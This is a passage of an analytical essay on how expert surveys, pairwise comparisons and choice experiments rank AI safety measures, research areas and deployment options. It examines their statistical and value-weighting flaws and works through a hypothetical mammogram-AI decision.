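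| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Release in stages | 59% | 51% | 62% | 58% | 41% |

Incident reporting has the highest average agreement, 81% against 77% for audits, but more experts put audits in their ten.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence of how large an effect is. If all the experts believed the figures in the invented example, they would agree that all four measures reduce severe incidents, and each measure would score 100%, even though audits prevent six times as many incidents as reporting. The word "effectively" may have led some experts to disagree when they expected only a small effect, but each had to decide what counts as small. A high score is useful because it means that few experts doubt a measure, but that measure could still achieve little.

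To combine the four columns into one ranking, someone also has to decide how much each risk counts. Capability restrictions, such as blocking a model from browsing the web, and data curation, which removes high-risk material from the training data, both average 57% agreement, so they tie if all four risks count equally. But 72% of the experts thought restrictions would protect critical sectors and only 33% thought they would reduce bias, compared with 51% and 66% for data curation. Moving any weight from bias to another risk puts restrictions ahead.

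Uuk and colleagues didn't ask the experts for these weights. The experts had to consider all the risks together when they chose their ten measures, so each must have privately weighed one risk against another.

### Votes for packages

Uuk and colleagues asked people to choose a package of measures in the question about ten measures, which is a strength of the survey. But they then counted votes for each measure separately, so the counts don't show which measures people chose together. Before the main survey, they had asked 15 people at a conference to rate 37 measures. One of them commented that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and will stop models that fail. Anyone who shares that view would choose audits and risk thresholds together, and might not want audits alone.

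Similar measures can also split the vote. The survey listed two kinds of model access for outside researchers, and both did better when experts rated measures individually than when they picked ten. Uuk and colleagues suggest that such measures may add less in combination, or that people answered inconsistently. An expert who thought the two were nearly the same would also have had good reason to include only one of them in the ten.

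Many of the gaps between measures are tiny. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and risk assessment before release came second, third and fourth, with 42, 41 and 40 votes. Uuk and colleagues name eight priority measures, each with votes from more than 40% of the experts and over 50% agreement on every risk. Filtering made the list with 32 votes. Staged release and devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety also passed both tests, but missed the list with 31 votes each. The second of these had more agreement than filtering on three of the four risks.

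The ranking also depends on the mix of experts. Of the 76 participants, 29 specialised in AI safety. Only 2 of these 29 chose risk assessment before a model is developed, compared with 24 of the other 47. Staged release was chosen by 17 of the safety specialists and 14 of the others. A survey with more safety specialists would probably have ranked staged release higher and early risk assessment lower. Only six participants worked in industry, where people are more likely to know what each measure would involve in practice.

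### Feasible, but at what cost?

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This keeps the experts from marking down a good idea because they expect politicians to reject it. But it also leaves out how much harder some measures are to carry out well than others. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overestimate what some measures would achieve in practice.

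The "not feasible" answer does little to correct this, because it meant only that the science or technology was too immature. No more than about 9% of the experts gave that answer for any measure, and Uuk and colleagues conclude that at least 91% considered every measure feasible. This conclusion is too strong, because it counts experts who answered "I don't know" as considering the measure feasible. About 30% of the experts answered "I don't know" on critical sectors for unlearning, a set of techniques for removing harmful abilities from a trained model.

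Uuk and colleagues also say that they did not fully consider costs, and that an expert may agree with a statement about a measure's effectiveness without supporting the measure. Two measures could get the same score even if one cost a hundred times as much as the other.

### Importance multiplied by tractability

Another survey did include money, though only as a fixed sum. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area. Each person first picked the fields they knew, then rated two statements about each area in those fields, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree":

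- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10m of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability and called the product "promise", which has a maximum of 25. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, while four rated its tractability. If a fourth person had rated its importance at 4, the average would have been 4.75 and the score 20.19, putting it in a tie just behind the area now ranked second.

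O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because one or both questions about them got fewer than three ratings. The omitted areas include auditing mechanisms and every area in privacy and fairness. Their absence does not mean that experts rated them poorly.

People also rated only the fields they had chosen, so different areas had different raters. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in each area, and people may think highly of their own subject. If the raters in one field are more generous than those in another, all of that field's areas move up the ranking. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether this happened.

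### Products that depend on the numbering

Multiplying the benefit of solving an area by the share of progress that funding would achieve estimates how much the funding would reduce harm. Suppose that solving one area would cut expected harm by 20%, and $10m would get researchers a tenth of the way. If harm falls in proportion to progress, the money would cut it by 2%. In another area, a full solution would cut harm by only 10%, but $10m would get researchers three tenths of the way, so the money would cut harm by 3%. Multiplying gives the right order because both figures have a true zero, where nothing is gained.

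Levels of agreement have no such zero. O'Brien and colleagues numbered them from 1 to 5, but they could just as well have used 0 to 4. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| Invented areas | Importance, 1–5 | Tractability, 1–5 | Product | Product if answers run from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.9 | **14.50** | 7.60 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 14.44 | **7.84** |

B now ranks above A, even though nobody has changed an answer. Numbering from 0 more heavily penalizes areas that do well on one question and badly on the other. If everybody strongly disagrees that money would help an area, it still gets up to 5 points of promise on the 1–5 scale but none on the 0–4 scale.

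The effect on the published ranking is small. When the scales are numbered from 0, the areas in 12th and 14th place swap, as they then score 10.00 and 10.06. Access control, with high importance (4.75) and low tractability (2.75), falls from 44th to 48th.

Adding the two averages would solve the numbering problem, since starting the scales from 0 would take two points off every total and leave the ranking unchanged. But someone would then have to decide how much a point of importance is worth compared with a point of tractability, and an area that money could not advance at all might still rank well. It would be better to keep the multiplication and ask experts for quantities, such as the percentage by which a solution would cut severe harm and the share of the work that $10m would pay for. Experts would find these harder to answer, and many would want to give a range.

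### Which ranks differ by more than chance

With so few raters, chance could explain many of the gaps. O'Brien and colleagues published variances, which measure how far the ratings spread around their average, for 15 areas: the five with the most agreement and the ten with the least. If I and T are the average ratings, s² the variance and n the number of raters, the standard error of an area's score is roughly:

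SE = √(T² × s²(I)/n(I) + I² × s²(T)/n(T))

Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth, at an average of 4.67 for importance (variance 0.50) and 4.22 for tractability (variance 0.44). The standard error of the product of these averages is then √(4.22² × 0.50/9 + 4.67² × 0.44/9) = 1.4. The last column of the table gives each area's distance from fourth place divided by the standard error of that distance. By the usual convention, a figure below about 2 means chance could explain the gap.

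| Published rank | Research area | Raters | Score | Standard error | Gap to fourth place, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.70 | 1.4 | – |
| 6 | Finding hidden capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 14–15 | 17.40 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 34 | Data-centre security | 7 | 14.20 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 71 | Causal incentives | 10 | 8.41 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

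The survey is precise enough to distinguish 4th place from 71st, but not from 14th or even 34th. Raters agreed closely about agent monitoring but disagreed sharply about data-centre security, so the true rank of data-centre security is very uncertain. The formula also treats ratings of importance and tractability as unrelated. If people who rate an area as important also tend to rate it as tractable, the standard errors are larger than the formula gives.

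None of the top three areas is among the 15. The top area's importance averaged 5.00, so all three people who rated it must have given it a 5. Their ratings have zero variance, so the formula would treat the area's importance as certain based on only three ratings.

O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and the broad pattern looks real. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities dominate the top of the list, while mathematical theories of how neural networks learn cluster at the bottom. A funder could reasonably use the survey to choose between those two groups, but it is much less useful for choosing among the top 15.

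### Comparing whole grants

Both surveys split the judgement into parts, either risk by risk or into importance and tractability. An alternative is to ask people how much better one whole option is than another. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) tried this with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They compared 15 pieces of research, from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

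Researchers used an app to compare two items at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm. For 15 items, this normally takes at most 45 comparisons, instead of the 105 needed to cover every pair. Each researcher spent one to two hours on this.

The researchers agreed fairly well about the order of the items but not about the ratios between their values. One researcher valued the top item about 130,000 times as much as the bottom one, and another valued it about 4 trillion times as much. People also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers along a chain of items implied that the top one was 400 times as valuable as the bottom one (2 × 100 × 2), but he put it at 33 times when he compared the two directly. Another, who was trying hard to be consistent, gave a ratio of 10 in one place and implied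 50,000 in another.

Sempere combined conflicting ratios by taking their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. For 400 and 33, this gives about 115, a figure the researcher never stated or implied. Averaging helps if the errors are random. However, Sempere had hoped for more consistent answers and became sceptical that the average was a good guess at the truth.

Later that year, Sempere, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, applied the approach to AI safety. Open Philanthropy is a large funder in this field, and six researchers compared nine of its grants. This took each of them about two to three hours:

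| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read about the grants | 10–30 minutes |
| Estimate their relative value in two ways | 20–40 minutes |
| See both results and give a best guess | 5–30 minutes |
| Discuss the disagreements | 1 hour |
| Give a new best guess | 5–30 minutes |

One of the two methods used the same app. In the other, people sorted the grants into categories, compared each with a reference grant in its category, and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. Most people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. The ranges one person gave for the same grant using the two methods often did not overlap.

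After the discussion, the ranges from different people mostly overlapped. For one grant, they included 48 to 90, 20 to 180, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. The overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because a range from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with nearly anything. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, and notes that people may also have given in to social pressure. He had also given them a briefing with some of his own opinions, which may have anchored their estimates.

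Some participants thought that certain grants might have done harm, which would make the value of those grants negative. The geometric mean doesn't work when some of the numbers are negative. Ratios don't make sense either, because a good grant can't meaningfully be called some number of times as valuable as a harmful one. Some participants found it easier to divide about 100 points among the grants.

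### What whole comparisons gain and lose

When people compare whole options, they don't need a list of attributes or defined ranges, and they can consider things that a list would miss. For example, Sempere asked for the value of the grants, not of the projects, so his participants had to allow for projects that would have found money elsewhere. Few lists of attributes would have included that. People can also allow for interactions, such as a grant that helps only because another one succeeded.

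The main drawback of expert rankings is that they don't show why two people disagree. Suppose one official thinks audits are twice as valuable as monitoring, and another thinks they are equally valuable. The second official may doubt that audits would cut incidents by 30%, or may accept that figure but care less about outside checking than the first official does. Evidence could settle a disagreement about the 30%, but not one about how much outside checking matters.

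Whole comparisons are also harder to reuse. If experts lower their estimate for audits to 20%, or someone proposes a new measure, an analyst with attribute weights can recalculate the ranking, while one with only whole comparisons has to ask everybody again.

Sempere's own advice is to use such comparisons for quick evaluations, for getting a first estimate where none exists, or for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he recommends modelling how a grant leads to its effects, step by step. He gives an example for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group known as GovAI. He assumes a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, a 90% chance that the company DeepMind builds it in that case, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that this goes well:

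0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

Sempere reports 0.081%, half as much, probably because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he uses ranges instead of single numbers, he gets 0.52%. The final figure is clearly unreliable, but any reader can find the slip, dispute the 5-point improvement and recalculate. Readers can't do this when a researcher only says that one grant is 3.3 times as valuable as another.

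### Ranking the risks instead

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, ranked risks rather than measures. In late 2025, 272 experts took part using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading the others'. They estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

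The experts estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains, organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, they gave only five a chance above 10%, but all 24 were still above 5%.

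The experts expected safeguards as a whole to help, but the comparison can't show which ones would. The term "cost-effective" also leaves the trade-off between cost and protection unspecified. To picture the second scenario, each expert had to decide which costs were justified, and those who imagined more expensive rules would expect more protection.

A ranking of risks doesn't determine a ranking of measures. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the best available measure lowers it to 19%, while another has a 10% chance and an equally expensive measure lowers it to 5%. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, a regulator should deal with the smaller risk first.

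Even the order of the risks depends on a value judgment. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. But the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. Averaging the severity levels treats each step between them as equally large, although "substantial" harm could mean up to 99 casualties, "severe" harm up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" harm more than a million. Someone who thinks the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" matters far more than the others would rank dangerous capabilities clearly first, if the estimates are right.

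The definitions also imply a dollar value for a life. Saeri and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100bn. If those two thresholds are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000. O'Brien and colleagues define severe harm as 100 deaths or $10bn, which implies $100m per life, a thousand times as much. An expert who follows the definitions applies these values, even though neither team meant to price lives and Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

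### Where the trade-offs went

All four teams had to deal with trade-offs somewhere, and mostly they settled them in the design or left them to each participant's private judgement:

| Ranking | Effect | Cost | How the trade-offs entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues, 27 measures | Agreement that it reduces each risk | Not fully considered | Privately, when experts chose ten measures |
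| O'Brien and colleagues, 105 research areas | Agreement that it reduces severe harm | Fixed at $10m over two years | Through the multiplication |
| Sempere, nine grants | Part of an overall judgement | Known, but kept separate from value | Privately, in each comparison |
| Saeri and colleagues, 24 risks | Harm under two scenarios | Left to each expert's idea of "cost-effective" | Through the severity scale |

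The regulator in the invented example still could not learn from any of these rankings whether preventing five more percentage points of incidents is worth $25m a year and five more weeks of delay. Longer surveys of the same experts would not solve the problem, because the experts had no special authority to answer that question.

The trade-off questions would take little time. With six attributes (four risks, cost and delay), an official would rank six improvements and then give five swing ratings. Uuk and colleagues asked each expert to give 108 ratings and choose ten measures, and 29 people started the survey without finishing it.

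The estimates would take much longer, and they have to come first because the swing questions depend on the ranges. For 27 measures, experts would have to estimate 54 costs and delays and 108 effects. Starting from the eight priority measures reduces these numbers to 16 and 32. Adding staged release and safety spending, which missed that list by one vote, raises them to 20 and 40. A few specialists could divide those 60 estimates among themselves before the interviews with officials begin.

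## Weighting safety against other aims in AI deployment

Choosing how to deploy an AI system is easier in one respect than choosing a safety measure. A hospital can measure a system's error rate, speed and cost, so an analyst can use real ranges in the interview questions. Some researchers have also asked the people the choice would affect.

### Who should read a mammogram?

In Australia, two specialists read each breast-screening image, and a third settles any disagreement. AI could take over part of this work. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 online. In this discrete choice experiment, each person answered ten questions, choosing each time between two imaginary screening programmes that differed on six attributes.

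Nobody had to state a weight. The researchers found the points for each level of each attribute that best explained the choices. Dividing each attribute's difference between worst and best by the sum of the six differences gives weights:

| Attribute | Worst to best level | Difference in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | AI alone, to two specialists who both see its results | 1.153 | 0.364 |
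| Owner | International company, to Australian health department | 0.840 | 0.265 |
| Accuracy | Better than 75% of radiologists, to better than all | 0.550 | 0.174 |
| Wait for results | 14 days, to 2 days | 0.360 | 0.114 |
| Women represented in the AI's data | About half, to all | 0.231 | 0.073 |
| Use of the woman's data | Only for her care or research, to improving the AI | 0.034 | 0.011 |

Each day of waiting subtracts 0.030 points, and replacing one of the two specialists with AI subtracts 0.300, so results would have to arrive ten days sooner to make up for the replacement. Under triage, specialists look only at the images that the AI doesn't rate as very low risk. This subtracts 0.628 points, so results would have to arrive 21 days sooner, but the current wait is only about 14 days. A faster service therefore can't make triage acceptable by itself, and neither can the full improvement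 in accuracy. The two together could, but they would not make up for using AI without any specialists.

These averages combine very different preferences. Pearce and colleagues found three groups: 40% cared most about accuracy, 42% strongly opposed AI, and 18% were concerned about it. The first group would accept triage if the AI outperformed about five percentage points more of the radiologists.

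An official can't use these weights to decide how many days of waiting are worth accepting to avoid a missed cancer, because the accuracy scale measures how many radiologists the AI outperforms. If radiologists are all about equally good, outperforming all of them may save few lives. People who disliked AI reading images alone may also have doubted the accuracy the survey told them to assume, in which case part of the weight they gave to the AI's role would reflect concern about safety.

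Women's preferences also matter for safety because women can decline screening. Pearce and colleagues estimate that ignoring these preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. If a programme lost 22% of its participants, and those who left had the same risk as those who stayed, it would have to find 28% more cancers per woman screened to find as many as before.

Ten questions per person were enough only because the researchers pooled the answers. Their formula has 11 coefficients, and each person answered eight questions designed to estimate them, plus two checks. In one check, 91% chose the clearly better option. In the other, which repeated a question, 74% gave the same answer both times. Eight answers of that quality can't determine a single official's weights, so swing weighting would be a better way to elicit them.

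Choice experiments on medical AI are now fairly common. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review, covers 27 studies, and ten of them expressed trade-offs in money or time. In those that used a price per month or per visit, people would pay 8 to 26 US cents more for each extra 1% of diagnostic accuracy. Others report only each attribute's share of the total, as in the table above. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, responsibility for treatment decisions accounted for 31.5% and explainability for 27.7%. These shares depend on the worst and best levels in each survey, so they can't show whether people in Singapore care more about explanations than Australians do.

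### Sixteen interviews about fraud detection

*Decoding Beyond the Algorithm* (Koster, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, instead used interviews to compare three partly hypothetical AI systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank could build one itself, commission one from a local firm or buy one from abroad. Koster interviewed 16 people, two or three for each of seven groups, such as developers, enforcement authorities and policy makers. Most of the interviewees worked on the data and AI team of the consultancy PwC, where he was an intern. He asked them to answer as their assigned group would, so the weights for policy makers are mostly consultants' guesses about what policy makers value.

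The thesis has 38 attributes in six groups. The best-worst method required each interviewee to make 67 comparisons, first between the groups and then between the attributes within each group. A one-hour interview would leave less than a minute for each comparison, even without an introduction. Some interviewees found the procedure complicated.

| System | Total with weights from the interviews (out of 600) | Total with equal weights |
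|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | 466.8 | 466.3 |
| Local firm | 463.4 | 462.9 |
| Foreign firm | 451.2 | 452.8 |

The interviews made almost no difference. One reason is that the computer program printed in the thesis calculates a score out of 100 for each of the six groups of attributes and adds the scores, so on average the weights that interviewees gave to the groups have no effect. The local firm's system is five points better on the technical attributes, and it would come first if that group had more than about 25% of the total weight, instead of a sixth, and the other groups shared the rest equally. But the interviewees ranked the technical group fourth of six and gave all the groups similar weights, so the in-house system would probably still have won if the program had used those weights.

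Koster also takes the small standard deviations of the totals, between 11 and 13 points, as a sign that the stakeholders agreed. But the program draws random weights in a way that usually puts nearly all of a group's weight on one attribute, so the totals would vary about this much even if all 16 people had given identical answers. For the same reason, the reported 60% confidence that the in-house system beats the local one is weak evidence of what the interviewees think.

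### Weights that nobody stated

In many demonstrations, researchers make up the weights instead of interviewing stakeholders. In *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020) proposed that a policy maker set the priorities of a system that approves loans. The system has three aims: profit, similar approval rates for applicants aged 25 or under and for older applicants, and similar error rates for the two groups. The policy maker uses AHP to compare the aims in pairs, and software then searches for the approval rules that best fit the answers.

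The questions are better than most because they compare specific amounts. One unit is $100 of profit per applicant or ten percentage points of the gap in either approval rates or error rates. In a "balanced" case, Zhang and colleagues set the weights at 0.4 for profit, 0.4 for approval rates and 0.2 for error rates. Compared with the rules that put profit first, the balanced rules narrow the approval gap from six points to one, which is worth $50 per applicant at these weights. They also widen the error gap by three points, a loss of $15, and reduce profit by $20, which leaves a net gain of $15 per applicant.

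No policy maker took part, so this shows that the software can follow a set of weights, but not that the weights match anyone's priorities. When error rates get 0.82 of the weight, the software recommends rules that lose $250 per applicant. A real policy maker would probably change the ratings after seeing that result.

People who do take part may not have settled priorities. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to judge the fairness of a credit-rating system. They could say which features mattered most, but some reordered them as they went on. They also wanted to adapt the standard measures of fairness. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a tool that lets people build measurable criteria from their own ideas of fairness. An analyst could use the tool before asking for weights, but would then need more than one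 session.

*Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) uses a robot as an example. In its AHP table, safety is "very strongly preferred" over speed (7) and "extremely preferred" over saving energy (9), while speed and energy are equal. The resulting weights are about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The suggested formula applies these weights to the expected number of collisions, the number of time steps and the watt-hours used. If the robot minimises this sum, avoiding one collision is worth only eight time steps, so it would accept a certain collision to finish nine steps sooner, despite the very strong preference for safety recorded in the table.

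The error comes from attaching weights to raw units that were not in the questions. Wohlrab and Garlan do say that analysts still need a way to find out which levels people consider good enough or unacceptable. A question such as "How many extra minutes would you accept to avoid one collision?" would avoid the error.

Wohlrab and Garlan's steps for handling conflict are more useful. If one person's answers are inconsistent, software identifies the three comparisons that clash. If several people disagree, they go through three rounds of the Delphi method, and anyone who still disagrees in the third is asked to explain why. The need for these rounds is judged by how similarly people rank the attributes. Checking how they rank the options would be better, since people who rank the attributes the same way can still disagree about whether audits or monitoring should come first. Wohlrab and Garlan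 planned to test the method on real stakeholders but had not yet done so.

In a more recent demonstration, Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) rank ten simulated diagnostic tools on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They apply five ranking methods to four sets of weights, each meant to represent a realistic hospital setting. This is a reasonable way to test how much the choice of method matters, and a tool that ranked first under every set of weights would be a safe recommendation. But if the top tool changes with the weights, choosing one requires weights from the hospital's own staff and patients.

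Other researchers want to calculate weights without asking anyone. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), a computer simulates military decisions and gives more weight to attributes whose variation between situations is more informative. Casualties get less weight if they are high in every scenario. Variation can show whether an attribute helps distinguish the options, but not how many casualties a commander should accept to complete a mission.

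Akay and colleagues write that an attribute with similar variance under every course of action should not get a high weight, but their first formula gives it the highest possible weight. For example, if one attribute has variances of 0.04 and 0.04 under two courses of action and another has variances of 0.09 and 0.01, the first gets a weight of 0.68 and the second gets 0.32.

### A small chance of severe harm

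Suppose a health official is choosing between two versions of an AI system that reads mammograms. The developer updates one version automatically, while the other stays fixed until someone has retested it. The self-updating version is better on everything a hospital normally measures, but it might cause a disaster. Each year, it misses five fewer cancers, gives results two days sooner and costs $1m less. The official values the fewer missed cancers at $1.5m a year and the faster results at $0.5m, so the total advantage, including the cost saving, is $3m a year.

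But a faulty update could make the system miss 3,000 cancers before anybody notices. At the official's everyday price of $300,000 per missed cancer, that would be a loss of $0.9bn. The official puts it at $3bn, because many women would stop trusting screening. If the official ranks gambles by their expected value, the two versions are equally good when the yearly chance of such a failure is:

p = $3m / $3bn = 1 in 1,000

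The interview can provide this threshold, but experts have to judge whether the real probability is above or below it. Nobody has seen a failure like this, so suppose their estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The table shows the expected loss per year, with figures above the $3m advantage in bold. It includes a lower and a higher value for the disaster in case the official's $3bn is wrong.

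| Yearly chance of failure (invented figures) | Disaster valued at $1bn | At $3bn | At $9bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.01m | $0.03m | $0.09m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1m | $0.3m | $0.9m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1m | $3m | **$9m** |
| 1 in 100 | **$10m** | **$30m** | **$90m** |

The self-updating version is better at all three values if the chance is below 1 in 3,000, and the fixed version is better at all three if it is above about 1 in 330. The official's judgement affects the choice only when the chance is between those two figures. Another hour of interviewing might narrow the official's $1bn to $9bn range, but the experts' estimates of the chance differ by a factor of 1,000.

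The recommendation can depend on how the analyst combines the estimates. If the highest and lowest are equally likely to be right, the chance of failure is their ordinary average, about 1 in 200. The expected loss is then $15m, and the fixed version is the better choice. An analyst who used the geometric mean instead would get a chance of about 1 in 3,200 and an expected loss of $0.9m, and would recommend the self-updating version. The ordinary average is correct here because the official faces a 50% chance of a 1-in-100 risk, however low the other estimate is.

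The high estimate therefore matters even if it is probably wrong. If the only possibilities are 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the fixed version is better whenever the high figure has more than about a 10% chance of being right. Asking the experts whether the chance is that high is more useful than asking them for a single best guess.

An official who refuses to put probabilities on the estimates could choose the version that minimises maximum regret. The self-updating version could turn out up to $27m a year worse than the fixed one, and the fixed version up to $3m a year worse than the self-updating one, so the official would choose the fixed version. Since this method depends only on the worst case, the analyst should at least ask what would have to go wrong, and in what order, for the 1-in-100 figure to be right.

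The official would learn very little by waiting. Suppose the high estimate has a 10% chance of being right and the self-updating version runs for a year without a failure. Under the high estimate of 1 in 100, a year without a failure was still 99% likely, so the chance that the estimate is right falls only to 9.9%. Finding out for certain before the first year would be worth up to about $2.7m for that year alone. Engineers could install deliberately faulty updates on a copy of the system and count how many cancers it missed before the hospital's checks caught the fault.
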